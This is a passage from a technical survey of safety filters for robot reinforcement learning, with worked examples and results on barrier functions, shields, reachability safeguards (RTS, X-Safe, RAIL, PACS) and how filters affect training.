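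For the car, take h = d − v²/10, the distance left over after full braking. The distance d changes at rate −v, and v changes at the rate of the acceleration a, so

dh/dt = −v − va/5.

With α = 1, the condition is −v − va/5 + d − v²/10 ≥ 0. At d = 15 m and v = 10 m/s, this becomes −10 − 2a + 5 ≥ 0, or a ≤ −2.5 m/s². The filter therefore replaces the proposed acceleration of +1 m/s² with −2.5 m/s², while the least-restrictive filter would not intervene yet.

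If the learner goes on proposing +1, the barrier filter increases the braking gradually to a peak of about 3.9 m/s² and then eases off, whereas the least-restrictive filter lets the car accelerate and then applies the full 5 m/s². The cost of the smoother ride is lost speed. At 10 m/s, the barrier filter starts to slow a coasting car 20 m from the wall, twice the distance it needs to stop. A larger α reduces this cost:

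| α | Car may coast at 10 m/s until | Highest acceleration allowed at 15 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m from the wall | −2.5 m/s² |
| 2 | 15 m | 0 m/s² |
| 4 | 12.5 m | 5 m/s² |
| 10 | 11 m | 20 m/s² (no real limit) |

As α grows, the filter behaves more and more like the least-restrictive one.

For a robot with several controls, the filter looks for the permitted action nearest to the proposal. If the controls enter the equations of motion linearly, ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a, the problem is

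minimise ‖a − a_proposed‖² subject to ∇h·(f(s) + g(s)a) ≥ −αh(s).

This is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. With one barrier, a formula gives the answer. The car takes the smaller of the proposed acceleration and 5(αh/v − 1).

With many barriers, the optimization program needs a solver. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) describes settings where this causes problems. An aircraft manufacturer would have to certify the solver for every flight scenario, and the solver might still miss a deadline or make a numerical error. In reinforcement learning, thousands of simulated robots may each need a solution at every step.

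The method divides the states into regions according to which barriers are restricting the action, and derives a formula for each region. Ten barriers give up to 1,024 regions, too many to search at every step, so the filter keeps using one formula until a simple test shows that the robot has left the region for that formula. It then calls the solver. This saves computation but assumes that the program has a solution in every state the robot visits.

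### When no action is good enough

That assumption fails if h relies on actions the robot cannot take. Suppose the car carries a fragile load and may brake at no more than 3 m/s², but its designer keeps h = d − v²/10. At 10 m/s and 13 m from the wall, the barrier condition with α = 1 requires braking of at least 3.5 m/s², so no permitted action satisfies it.

A common remedy is to let the filter violate the condition but penalize the violation heavily. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) adds a slack variable ε ≥ 0, the amount by which an action may fall short of the condition, and multiplies it by a penalty as large as 10¹². The program then always returns an answer if some action is within the actuator limits. For the loaded car, the answer is to brake at 3 m/s², and the car hits the wall at about 4.7 m/s.

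Slack does limit the damage in milder cases. Cheng and colleagues write the barrier condition for discrete time steps as

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η)h(current state) − ε,

with η between 0 and 1. They prove that if the required slack stays at or below some ε throughout a slightly enlarged safe set, the robot never leaves the states with h ≥ −ε/η. With η = 0.1 and a slack of 5 cm, it could lose up to 50 cm of margin. The loaded car has no such limit, because its h keeps falling however hard it is allowed to brake.

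A better choice for the car is h = d − v²/6, which accounts for the braking limit. Full permitted braking then satisfies the condition everywhere in the safe set. Such a function is harder to find for a complicated robot, and an invalid guess can look safe in tests. In a pendulum experiment by Oh and colleagues, adding a torque limit made a hand-designed barrier invalid. All 20 test runs stayed safe, even though the disturbance was chosen to defeat that filter.

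Oh and colleagues avoid the guesswork by using the value function V as the barrier. Their filter requires the worst possible next value to be at least β(V), a fraction of the current value such as 0.9V. The reachability fallback always satisfies this, because by definition it keeps the worst next value at or above V. Any action that passes the filter keeps the next value at or above zero, so a permitted action will also exist at the next step. The filter is therefore recursively feasible on the largest safe set, provided V is exact.

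### Between one check and the next

The condition on dh/dt applies to a controller that reacts continuously, but a computer chooses an action and holds it until the next check. With α = 10, the car may coast at 10 m/s when it is 11 m from the wall, since dh/dt = −10 and αh = 10. If the next check comes after 0.1 s, the car has exactly the 10 m it needs to stop. If it comes after 0.2 s, the car has only 9 m and will crash.

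The discrete-time condition of Cheng and colleagues solves this by checking the predicted state at the end of the step. With steps of 0.1 s and η = 0.1, the car at 15 m and 10 m/s must keep h at or above 4.5 m, so it must brake at about 2.47 m/s², almost the same as in the continuous calculation. With steps of 0.2 s, the filter would automatically account for the longer delay.

Checking only the end of a step can miss a collision partway through. This can't happen to the car, whose margin never rises while it holds one action, but a fast drone could hit a thin pole between two safe positions. In such cases the designer has to check the whole path covered during the step, as RTD does with its reachable sets.

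### Chattering

Least-restrictive filters also tend to switch rapidly between the learner and the fallback. Suppose the car's brakes are guaranteed to give only 4 m/s², so V = d − v²/8, but today they give 5. The filter brakes fully at the edge of the safe set. Because the brakes exceed the guarantee, V rises by about 0.25 m per tenth of a second at 10 m/s. Accelerating at the learner's preferred 1 m/s² for a tenth of a second lowers V by about 1.25 m. After roughly five steps of braking, the filter can let the learner accelerate for one step before it has to brake again.

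A barrier condition with a suitable β avoids these jumps because the correction grows as the margin shrinks. Oh and colleagues tested the difference on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables and 12 controls. An adversary could push anywhere on its body in any direction with up to 50 N of force, and the robot failed if a corner of its torso came within 10 cm of the ground.

The robot is too complex for a grid, so one neural network learned to keep it safe, another learned to push it over, and a third learned the value of each combination of state, action and push. The filter uses these networks directly and needs no equations of motion. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 16% without a filter, 38% with a least-restrictive filter and 100% with the barrier filter. The least-restrictive filter switched so often that the robot hardly moved forward.

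Oh and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in the learned value function, which matter more when a filter waits until the last moment to act. As a result, the smoother filter changed the learner's actions less in practice, although in theory it intervenes earlier. Passing all 50 trials is not a worst-case guarantee, since a filter that fails 6% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing so. The proof for the learned version covers only pushing strategies close to the one the adversary learned. For stronger evidence, Oh and colleagues suggest statistical calibration or simulating, while the robot runs, how the contest between robot and adversary would unfold.

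### Shields as games

If a designer can describe the world with a finite number of states, a computer can compute exactly which actions are safe. Researchers usually call the resulting filter a shield. The calculation treats safety as a game in which the controller chooses an action and the environment chooses one of its possible results. It starts with all non-failure states, then repeatedly removes every state from which no action is sure to lead to a remaining state. When no more states can be removed, those left form the largest controlled-invariant safe set.

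For a simple version of the car, divide the road into cells. The car moves a whole number of cells per step, and this number can change by at most one from step to step. Suppose it has 5 free cells ahead and has just moved 4:

1. The calculation first removes the state with 0 free cells and a last move of 2, because the car must now move at least 1 and hits the wall.
2. It then removes the state with 2 free cells and a last move of 3. Moving 2 leads to the state just removed, and any longer move hits the wall.
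3. Finally, it removes the state with 5 free cells and a last move of 4. Moving 3 leads to the state removed in step 2, and moving 4 or 5 leaves too little room to slow down.

With 6 free cells, the car can move 3, 2, 1 and then 0, and stop exactly at the wall. The shield permits only 3 as the first move. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) call such a shield maximally permissive, since it blocks an action only if allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee. It is the finite-state version of a least-restrictive filter.

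During operation, the shield looks up the permitted actions in a table, and its main weakness is the size of that table. In the example, the state had to include the last move as well as the position, because the car's speed matters. Cano and colleagues study shields that also limit quantities such as acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Checking acceleration takes three consecutive positions, and checking jerk takes four. On a road with 100 cells, a straightforward game for jerk would have 100⁴, or 100 million, histories.

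They prove that the shield needs one position fewer, since the possible next state supplies the last one, and that in general it can't work with less. This reduces the number of histories for jerk to a million. They also solve the limits in order, starting with speed. If the speed limit is 5 cells per step in either direction, at most 1,100 of the 10,000 pairs of positions are possible, and the calculation for acceleration can ignore the rest.

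Shields can also enforce rules about the order of events, such as "after stopping at the line, wait until the crossing is clear". Designers write these rules in temporal logic and translate them into a small automaton that tracks what has happened. The game then includes the automaton's state, which multiplies the number of states again. Teams of robots also make the table larger. Kushwaha and Biron describe work that compares one shield for a whole team with separate shields for groups of agents. If each robot has five actions, a team of four has 625 joint actions, while each group of two has 25.

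Krasowski describes a probabilistic shield that blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. It has no worst-case guarantee, but it lets the robot act where no action is completely safe. Every shield's guarantee applies to the finite model. If one cell covers both a safe and an unsafe position, the designer must treat the whole cell as unsafe, and a finer grid makes the table bigger.

### Replace, project or mask

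There are three main ways to deal with unsafe actions. Replacement discards the unsafe action and uses the fallback. Projection changes it to the nearest safe action, as the quadratic program does. Masking removes unsafe actions from the learner's options before it chooses.

Masking is simple when there are only a few actions, since the filter can check each one and remove those that fail. With continuous actions, masking needs a description of the whole safe set and a way to map the learner's choices into it. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot arms by shrinking all movements in a given direction by the same factor. If a joint can move up to 15 milliradians per step, but only the first 6 in the chosen direction are safe, the factor is 6/15 = 0.4. The table compares the three methods, with standing still as the fallback for replacement.

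| Proposed movement | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Replacement needs only a yes-or-no check and one safe action, but it can cause sudden stops. Projection changes the action as little as possible, but it turns every unsafe proposal into a movement at the limit of what is safe, so the arm often ends up close to obstacles. Masking maps different proposals to different actions and slows the arm as it approaches an obstacle, but it also changes actions that were already safe.

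In 2023, Krasowski and five colleagues published a comparison of the three methods on two tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor. Only the learners with a provable safeguard were guaranteed to stay safe, and replacement performed best despite being the simplest method. Balancing may favour replacement, because a fallback that returns the pendulum to upright also does the learner's task.

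A fallback that stops a robot arm is little help when the arm is reaching into a cluttered bin. Beaudin and colleagues tested X-Safe on a simulated arm that had to pick out a can from among other objects and drop it into a second bin. They compared it with RAIL, a 2025 filter that corrects unsafe plans using reachable sets for a simplified model of the arm. All versions used the same trained policy, and the X-Safe evaluation covered 200 episodes.

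| Safeguard | Task success | Time steps in collision | Time steps with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 31.3% | 0% |
| RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% | 22.5% |
| X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% | 54.2% |

X-Safe intervened more than twice as often as RAIL but reduced performance much less. How often a filter intervenes is therefore a poor measure of how much it harms performance. Many of X-Safe's corrections only slowed the arm near an obstacle.

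X-Safe needs only a collision checker, such as those in robot simulators, and no equations of motion. It samples joint positions in a region around the current one, cuts away those in collision and repeats until a statistical test passes. With the settings used, the test is meant to give 99.5% confidence that at most 2% of the remaining region is in collision. The confidence that this holds for every action in a sequence of eight is 96%.

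This guarantee concerns the volume of the region, not the action the policy chooses. If the policy prefers movements towards the can, and the undetected 2% is next to the can, the risk could be much higher than 2%. Beaudin and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the policy chooses uniformly within the region, and they add samples around the intended movement to reduce the problem. With natural logarithms, their formula requires about 2,100 samples per test at these settings, but the experiments used 1,024. The low collision rate is therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

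X-Safe was also tested on a real robot arm with an obstacle in its usual path. Without a safeguard, the arm succeeded in 13 of 25 runs but hit something in every run. With X-Safe, it succeeded in 11 and never collided, but successful runs took an average of 97 seconds instead of 54.

### Safe but stuck

A filter can keep a robot safe but prevent it from reaching its goal. Suppose a pillar stands between the robot and its goal, and the learner keeps proposing to drive straight ahead. Near the pillar, projection removes the forward part of the movement, and since there is no sideways part, the robot stops. Kushwaha and Biron list such deadlocks, along with infeasible programs, as an open problem for filters based on barrier functions.

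The choice of fallback can greatly affect task success. When X-Safe can't certify a region in time, it moves the arm towards the centre of the best region it has found, away from the obstacles. It used this fallback in only about 4% of time steps, but when Beaudin and colleagues replaced it with stopping, task success fell from 66% to 44% because the arm got stuck next to obstacles.

A fallback that moves the arm away from an obstacle can cause a different problem, livelock. On the real arm, the policy moved the arm towards the obstacle and the fallback moved it back in nearly the opposite direction, so it sometimes went back and forth until the run failed. A filter that checks one short movement at a time cannot find a route round the obstacle, so either the policy has to propose one or the system needs a planner that can compare complete manoeuvres.

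## Letting a learner choose among verified plans

RTD can compare complete manoeuvres, but it relies on hand-tuned waypoints, which reinforcement learning can replace. The learner picks the parameters of a plan, such as the speed to reach and the distance to move sideways, while an ordinary tracking controller computes the motor commands. A reachability check then determines whether the robot may carry out the plan.

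### One decision, step by step

Shao and colleagues built Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS) on this idea. They compute the reachable sets for a whole family of plans before training begins. Each planning cycle then has five steps:

1. **Propose.** The agent observes its speed and the nearest obstacles, and proposes parameters for the next plan. The robot's present motion fixes the remaining parameters, so the new plan starts at the speed the robot already has.
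2. **Check.** The algorithm extracts the reachable set for this one plan and compares it with every obstacle, one short time interval at a time. A six-second plan for their simulated car has 120 intervals.
3. **Adjust.** If the set touches an obstacle, the algorithm samples other parameters, sorts them by distance from the proposal and takes the first that passes the check.
4. **Fall back.** If no sample passes, the robot continues its previous plan, which ends at a standstill.
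5. **Learn.** The algorithm stores the observation, the original proposal, the reward and the next observation, and uses them to improve the policy.

In the earlier example of an obstacle 18 m ahead, the reachable set allowed speeds up to 10.9 m/s. If the learner proposes 12 m/s and the samples are 0.5 m/s apart, the car drives at 10.5 m/s. If the obstacle were only 10 m away, even the slowest plan in that family, at 8 m/s, might need 10.7 m, so the car would continue its previous plan and brake.

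The stored experience records 12 m/s as the action, although the reward and the next state come from driving at 10.5 m/s. The agent therefore learns what happens when it proposes 12 m/s with the safeguard switched on. The algorithm also returns the distance between the proposal and its replacement, here 1.5 m/s, which a designer can subtract from the reward.

The safety proof is the same induction as for RTD, so training can start from a random policy.

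Choosing plan parameters doesn't make a learner safe unless each plan is also verified. In *Bridging the gap between Learning-to-plan, Motion Primitives and Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kicki, Tateo and colleagues (2024) also train a network to output the parameters of whole trajectories, which are smooth curves for a robot arm. They enforce the constraints with Lagrange multipliers but penalise violations only along the average trajectory the network proposes, so the varied trajectories the agent tries during training can still break the limits. They suggest not executing the worst of these on a real robot.

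### What the learner added and what the planner added

Shao and colleagues tested RTS in simulation. A car had to drive 500 m past randomly placed obstacles, and a quadrotor had to fly through a 100 m tunnel full of them. They compared RTS with a learner that had no safeguard and with two versions of RTD. One version chose each plan using the same reward the learner received. The other headed for waypoints from a carefully tuned route planner. They tested each method in 500 runs.

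| Method | Car: reached goal | Car: crashed | Drone: reached goal | Drone: crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner with RTS | 100% | 0% | 83.4% | 0% |
| Learner with RTS, short list of plans | 88.0% | 0% | 71.8% | 0% |
| Learner without safeguard | 82.4% | 17.6% | 0% | 100% |
| RTD, learner's reward | 42.8% | 0% | 58.6% | 0% |
| RTD, hand-tuned waypoints | 90.2% | 0% | 76.2% | 0% |

The unprotected car also crashed in 40.2% of its 20,000 training episodes, or about 8,000 times. The car with RTS never crashed in training.

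The drone that crashed in every test had learned to crash, because it lost reward for each moment it spent in the tunnel and a crash ended the losses. The reward formulas for the car and the drone include no penalty for the collision itself, which works for a learner that can't collide but puts one that can at a disadvantage. The unprotected learners would probably have done better with a better-designed reward.

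The comparison with RTD is fairer because RTD also uses reachable sets to rule out collisions. When RTD was given the learner's reward, it optimized only to the end of the current plan and often got stuck. The learner, trained on the consequences of whole journeys, drove slowly near obstacles and fast elsewhere. It did better than the hand-tuned planner without anyone choosing waypoints. The difference was larger in a third task, swinging up a pendulum by moving a cart along a short track. The learner with RTS succeeded in 99.6% of tests. RTD with the same reward never succeeded, because it kept moving the cart back and forth to collect a small reward for staying near the middle.

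The planner's reachable sets prevented collisions, and the learner made the long-term choices that had previously needed hand tuning. Shao and colleagues report that the safeguard intervened in 3.3% of cases for the car and 90.6% for the drone, so the drone seldom flew the plan the learner had proposed in the tunnel. The hand-tuned planner reached the goal there less often than the learner did, but earned a slightly higher mean reward, −55 against −63.

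The car needed 0.058 s to choose and check a plan, well within the 2 s it had between decisions. Shao and colleagues set the interval that long because learners that decided more often kept changing lanes.

### The bound behind the guarantee

The RTS theorem holds only if the sampled error bound covers every error the robot can make while following a plan. Shao and colleagues use a simplified motor to justify simulating only the corners of each range.

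Take a motor that moves a cart along a line. Its controller accelerates the cart by 4 m/s² for every metre it lags behind the plan and by 4 m/s² for every metre per second it is too slow. If the plan accelerates steadily at 1 m/s², the cart settles 0.25 m behind it. At 2 m/s² it settles 0.5 m behind. In general the error at time t is

error(t) = c(t) · k,

where k is the planned acceleration and c(t) doesn't depend on k. Doubling k doubles the error at every moment, so among all plans with k between −2 and 2 m/s², the two extremes have the largest errors. Simulating those two is enough. Shao and colleagues argue that a similar result holds for the smoother plans they actually use, and when the motor reaches its limit.

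For a complete robot, they assume that the largest motor errors also produce the largest error in the robot's position, which need not be true. Suppose a car follows lane changes to within 0.1 m at 10 m/s and 0.2 m at 20 m/s, but sways at 15 m/s and strays by 0.3 m. The corner simulations, at 10 and 20 m/s, would give a bound of 0.2 m, so at 15 m/s the car could leave its certified set by 0.1 m.

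Dividing the ranges more finely leaves less room for such a peak. For the car, Shao and colleagues split heading, speed and steering angle into 130 combinations of ranges. But each additional variable doubles the number of corners of each combination, so the method needs much more computation for robots with many state variables.

The 20,000 training episodes without a crash are decent evidence that the bound was adequate for the simulated car, although a car can exceed its bound without hitting anything. They can't show that the bound would hold for a real car, because the simulator used the same equations as the bound.

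### Choosing manoeuvres in traffic

A driver on a motorway has so few sensible manoeuvres that a computer can check them all before the learner chooses. In a 2020 study with Xiao Wang and Matthias Althoff, Krasowski let the agent change to the left lane, change to the right lane, or stay in its lane. For each manoeuvre, a planner generates trajectories of up to 2.7 s, adds full braking at the end, and checks them against the reachable sets of nearby vehicles. The agent may choose only among manoeuvres with a verified trajectory. If no manoeuvre has one, a cruise controller that provably keeps a safe distance takes over.

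The tests used about five hours of recorded traffic from German motorways. Krasowski and colleagues replaced one car in each recording with the agent, whose goal was to reach that car's final position. They trained two kinds of neural network, one with a memory of earlier moments and one without.

| Agent | Reached goal | Caused a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, no memory | 97.1% | 0.8% |
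| Unprotected, with memory | 95.0% | 1.3% |
| Safeguarded, no memory | 75.4% | 0% |
| Safeguarded, with memory | 87.5% | 0% |

The learner became safer but somewhat less successful here, whereas the car with RTS improved in both respects. The test itself may explain part of the loss. The human drivers in the recordings sometimes followed the car ahead more closely than the safe distance allows, so the agent had to reach the same place in the same time while keeping a larger gap. The recorded cars also never react, so none would slow down to let the agent in.

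Checking every manoeuvre takes a lot of computation. Krasowski and colleagues report that it made training 16 times slower, although their figures of 5.46 s and 0.112 s per training step differ by a factor of nearly 50. RTS avoids much of this work because it checks alternatives only when the proposal fails.

City junctions need a longer list of manoeuvres. In a 2022 study with Yinqiang Zhang and Althoff, Krasowski combined three lane choices, three directions at the junction and seven accelerations to get 63. Each manoeuvre ends with a fallback in which the car either brakes to a standstill or accelerates until it has cleared the junction and then brakes. The second fallback is necessary because a car that stops in the middle of a junction isn't safe.

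The safeguard makes two checks. The lane check keeps the car a safe distance from vehicles going the same way. The junction check lets the car enter only if no other vehicle could occupy the shared part of the junction at the same time. The table gives the range of test results at three junctions in Aachen.

| Checks in use | Reached goal | Caused a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 44–75% | 1.4–7.2% |
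| Lane only | 55–76% | 1.9–4.6% |
| Junction only | 30–52% | 2.4–4.9% |
| Both | 25–30% | 0% |

The lane check alone raised the success rate at two of the three junctions. The junction check made the agent so cautious. It ignores right of way, so a car on the main road waits for any car on a side road that could physically pull out, even though that driver has to give way. At a fourth, more complicated junction, the safeguarded agent mostly stood still, and the researchers left that junction out of the study, along with pedestrians and cyclists. The guarantee held, but a car that gets across less than a third of the time is not much use. Krasowski and colleagues propose adding more traffic rules to the check.

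### A robot arm beside a person

A person next to a robot arm can change direction at any moment, so a plan that was safe when the learner chose it may become unsafe before it ends. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) therefore check for safety more often than the learner makes a choice. Five times a second, the learner picks a target angle for each of the arm's six joints, up to 0.4 radians from the joint's current angle, and a planner turns these targets into a smooth path. The safeguard checks that path 250 times a second while the arm is moving.

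Each check determines whether the arm could follow the path for another 4 ms and still brake to a standstill before any part of the person could reach it. The calculation assumes that no part of the body moves faster than 2 m/s, a figure from an industrial safety standard. If the check fails, the arm slows down along its path and speeds up again once a later check passes.

A joint turning at 2 radians per second needs about 0.2 s to stop at the maximum braking of 10 radians per second squared. In that time, a person's hand could move 40 cm. At a quarter of the speed, the joint stops in 0.05 s and the hand could move only 10 cm, so a slower arm can work much closer to a person. Checks are frequent for the same reason, since the hand could move 40 cm between two of the learner's decisions but only 8 mm between two checks.

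Thumm and Althoff trained the arm in simulation next to a recorded human figure that walked up to a table and worked with a wrench. In one experiment with random targets, agents with and without the safeguard both reached about 65% of the targets, but the arm without the safeguard struck the figure in about 20% of episodes. The safeguarded arm never hit the figure while moving. In about 10% of its episodes, the figure walked into the stationary arm, which the guarantee permits.

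In the other experiment, the person stood on the shortest path to the target. The unprotected agent collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and never learned to go around the person. The safeguarded agent did learn this, which Thumm and Althoff attribute to its episodes no longer ending in a collision.

These results come from a single recorded motion, with small random shifts in its position and starting time. The check also assumes that the arm follows its planned path exactly, though Thumm and Althoff point to an existing method that could account for tracking error.

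### Planning around the shield

A safeguard that only stops the robot can leave it stuck in front of an obstacle. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) lets the agent predict what the shield will do and look for a better route.

Dyna-Q is a learning method for small worlds with a finite number of states. It keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total reward that follows action a in state s. It also remembers the result of every action it has tried, and replays these memories to update the table more often. Jin and colleagues use that memory as a simulator once training is over. At each step, the algorithm checks whether the learned policy is safe for the next few steps. If not, it does the following:

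1. Copy the values for all states that the agent could reach in that time.
2. Simulate many actions in those states, with the shield replacing the unsafe ones.
3. Update the copied value of each proposed action with the result of the action that the shield would allow.
4. Take the best action according to the copy, provided it is safe, then discard the copy and start again.

Suppose the table gives "right" a value of 45 and "up" a value of 43, but a new wall now blocks the way right. An ordinary shield stops the agent each time it tries to go right, but the table doesn't change, so the agent keeps trying forever. In the simulation, going right means standing still and losing 1 point. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first new estimate for "right" is −1 + 0.99 × 45 = 43.55. Each update moves the copied value a tenth of the way towards the latest estimate. After about 14 updates, "right"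 falls below 43 and the agent goes up instead.

Jin and colleagues tested the method on grids of 36 or 49 cells that changed after training. When new obstacles blocked the learned path, the unshielded agent hit them and the agent with the stopping shield got stuck. An agent that checked only its immediate action went in a loop. An agent that looked one step further found a way through, with paths on average 6% longer than the best possible. Looking two steps further reduced the excess length to 5% but raised computation time from 1.15 to 1.76 s per step.

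In a second world, a gate stayed shut until the third time step. The stopping shield did best there because the agent waited at the gate, which soon opened. If the gate had stayed shut longer, waiting would have been the wrong choice.

The method needs a fallback controller supplied separately, and it would have difficulty with moving obstacles. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of either grid.

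### Policies that learned by imitation

Many recent robot policies learn by copying human demonstrations. A diffusion policy, for example, starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of movements like those in its training data. It outputs a short run of actions at a time, so a safeguard can check them before the robot moves. However, the demonstrations seldom show a safeguard stepping in, so the policy may be unable to continue the task afterwards.

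*RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) introduced the filter that Beaudin and colleagues later compared with X-Safe. The filter lets the policy propose any sequence of actions, because restricting it to a family of simple plans, as RTS does, would lose the detailed movements that make imitation useful. RAIL checks the part of the sequence that the robot is about to execute, typically 8 or 16 actions, and then looks for a simple stopping manoeuvre from where that part ends. If either step fails, the robot follows the stopping manoeuvre it already has.

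The check has to cover the arm's movement between one action and the next. If a joint turns at 1 radian per second and can accelerate at up to 2 radians per second squared, it turns by at most 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11 radians in a tenth of a second. The filter uses such ranges to enclose all the space the arm could reach. Jung and colleagues take the acceleration limit from the demonstrations and add a small margin. A movement with greater acceleration than any in the demonstrations could therefore break the bound, a problem similar to the one with the sampled bounds in RTS.

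In a simulated maze, the diffusion policy alone always reached the goal, but only 15% of its runs were free of violations. The stopping planner alone reached the goal safely in 58% of runs, and the two combined did so in 97%. The training data deliberately included collisions with the walls, so the result shows that the filter can impose a rule the policy never learned.

Picking a can out of clutter was harder. The policy alone succeeded in 78% of runs, partly by shoving other objects aside, but only 58% of runs succeeded without a violation. RAIL raised the rate of safe success to 68%, but the task took almost twice as many steps because the policy and the filter often conflicted. Across 32 policies, the filter's effect on the rate of safe success ranged from −18 to +16 percentage points. On average, policies that replanned after 8 actions gained more than those that replanned after 16.

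Jung and colleagues recorded no collisions with RAIL, but Beaudin and colleagues recorded some in their own tests, so the guarantee evidently doesn't hold in every setup.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, try to avoid the conflict by never changing the robot's path. Their filter, PACS, draws a smooth trajectory through all the positions the policy proposes. It checks up to 1,000 times a second whether the arm could still stop in time and, if necessary, slows the arm along that trajectory. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but not speeds, so its inputs from a slow or stationary arm are much like those in its training data.

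PACS can also permit gentle contact, which a robot needs in order to take something from a person's hand. It then limits the impact energy to 0.265 joules for a free hand, 0.014 for a hand that the robot could trap, and 0.001 near the eye. If the moving part of the arm has an effective mass of 2 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of about 51, 12 and 3 cm/s.

Römer and colleagues tested the filter on a real arm that sorted blocks next to a person, took blocks from a moving hand, and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. Each policy ran 30 times per task. On average, the policies succeeded in 80% of runs with the filter and 79% without it. Without the filter, the arm broke the safety rules in every run and for 56% of the time. A violation meant moving too fast where contact was possible, so most violations were not collisions.

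In the sorting task, a filter based on control barrier functions succeeded in 43% of runs, compared with 80% for PACS. The filter pushed the arm away from the person into positions absent from the demonstrations, and the policy often failed to recover. The gap was wider in simulation, where the filter succeeded in 4% of runs and PACS in 72% across three tasks. Also in simulation, converting the policy's movements into joint trajectories, as PACS does, lowered success from 91% to 70% even with the safety check switched off.

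A frozen policy benefits from staying on its path, while a learner that trains with its safeguard, as in RTS, can adapt to having its plans changed. Because PACS keeps the arm on its path, it can only wait when something blocks the way. A person's hand usually moves, but if someone leaves a box in the path, the arm stops in front of it and stays there. Römer and colleagues leave replanning around such obstacles to future work.

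## How a safeguard changes what is learned

PACS protects policies that were trained without it, while RTS uses its safeguard from the first training episode. A learner that trains with a safeguard experiences only the results of corrected actions, which can hide information from it. A safeguard that blocks safe actions also lowers the best result any learner can reach, but if it blocks only unsafe actions, the learner can still reach the best safe policy. Many researchers have therefore been only partly right to assume that training with a safeguard makes learning harder and the final policy worse.

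### Different proposals, same action

In an earlier example, a barrier filter changed a proposed acceleration of +1 m/s² to −2.5 m/s² for a car moving at 10 m/s, 15 m from a wall. If the learner had proposed +2 m/s², the filter would also have changed it to −2.5 m/s². Either way, the car reaches the same next state and earns the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) calls this action aliasing.

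Suppose the best action in this state is to brake slightly harder, at 3 m/s². A learner that proposes +1 and explores by varying its proposals with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² would try +0.5 and +1.5 and find no difference. It would see an action other than −2.5 only if it proposed something below −2.5, which is more than seven standard deviations from +1.

Masking avoids this problem because different proposals still lead to different movements. Replacement makes it worse, since every unsafe proposal in a given state leads to the same fallback.

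Training without the filter does not discourage a policy from proposing +1 here, so the policy may keep proposing unsafe actions that the filter has to correct, and the robot may chatter back and forth at the edge of what is safe. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) shows this with a Crazyflie, a very small drone. A controller trained without the filter followed its path poorly once the filter was on, while one trained with the filter flew more smoothly and accurately.

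### Part of the environment or part of the policy

An engineer can build a projection filter into training in two ways. If the filter is part of the environment, the learning algorithm learns from the proposed action and what happened next, but has no access to the corrected action. If the filter is part of the policy, it forms the last layer of the neural network, and the algorithm learns from the corrected action.

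The difference matters for algorithms that train two networks, an actor and a critic. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after action a in state s. The actor proposes actions, and training shifts its proposals in the direction that increases Q.

With the filter in the environment, Q has the same value for every proposal above −2.5 m/s². An accurate critic is therefore flat there, and its slope gives the actor no direction. With the filter in the policy, the critic rates only executed actions, so it can correctly indicate that braking harder than 2.5 m/s² would be better. But the actor needs to know how to change its proposal, and by the chain rule

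slope for the proposal = slope of Q at the executed action × rate at which the executed action changes with the proposal.

The executed action is the smaller of the proposal and −2.5. Raising the proposal from +1 to +1.1 doesn't change the executed action, so the second factor is zero and the actor again learns nothing.

If the car can also steer, the actor loses only part of the gradient. The limit on acceleration doesn't affect steering, so the actor can still learn to steer better, but not to brake harder. In general, a projection removes the part of the gradient perpendicular to the limit. Where two limits meet at a corner, it can remove the whole gradient, and Markgraf and colleagues give an example of a policy that gets stuck at such a corner.

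The best achievable return is provably the same whether the engineer treats the safety filter as part of the agent or as part of the environment. For some algorithms, the training updates are identical too. A2C, for example, uses a critic that rates only states, and it makes a proposed action more likely if the result was better than expected. A proposed action leads to the same result under either treatment, so A2C makes the same updates.

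TD3, which uses a deterministic policy and a critic that rates actions, does behave differently. In the policy version, the projection removes part of the gradient however good the critic is. In the environment version, the gradient disappears completely only if the critic is perfect. A real network tends to round off the edge at −2.5, and this error may help by leaving a slight slope for the actor to follow.

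Markgraf and colleagues tested both versions on balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering a point robot past obstacles, and managing a building's energy use. Over seven training runs per method, TD3 did clearly better with the filter in the environment than in the policy on every task except the pendulum, where the results were similar. Several runs with the filter in the policy never converged.

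### Making corrections visible

The usual remedy when the filter is part of the environment is to subtract a penalty from the reward,

w‖a − a_safe‖²,

where a_safe is the executed action and w is a weight. With w = 0.1, proposing +1 m/s² in the example costs 1.2 and proposing +2 costs 2.0. The learner now has a reason to lower its proposal until it reaches −2.5, where the penalty is zero.

In principle, this penalty doesn't change the best achievable return. For any policy that triggers corrections, there is another that proposes the corrected actions itself, so it drives the same way and avoids the penalty. But a policy that varies its actions at random can't always do this. If its proposals have a mean of −2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, half of them trigger a correction. To reduce that to about 2%, the policy has to shift its mean to −3.5, which is harder braking than necessary.

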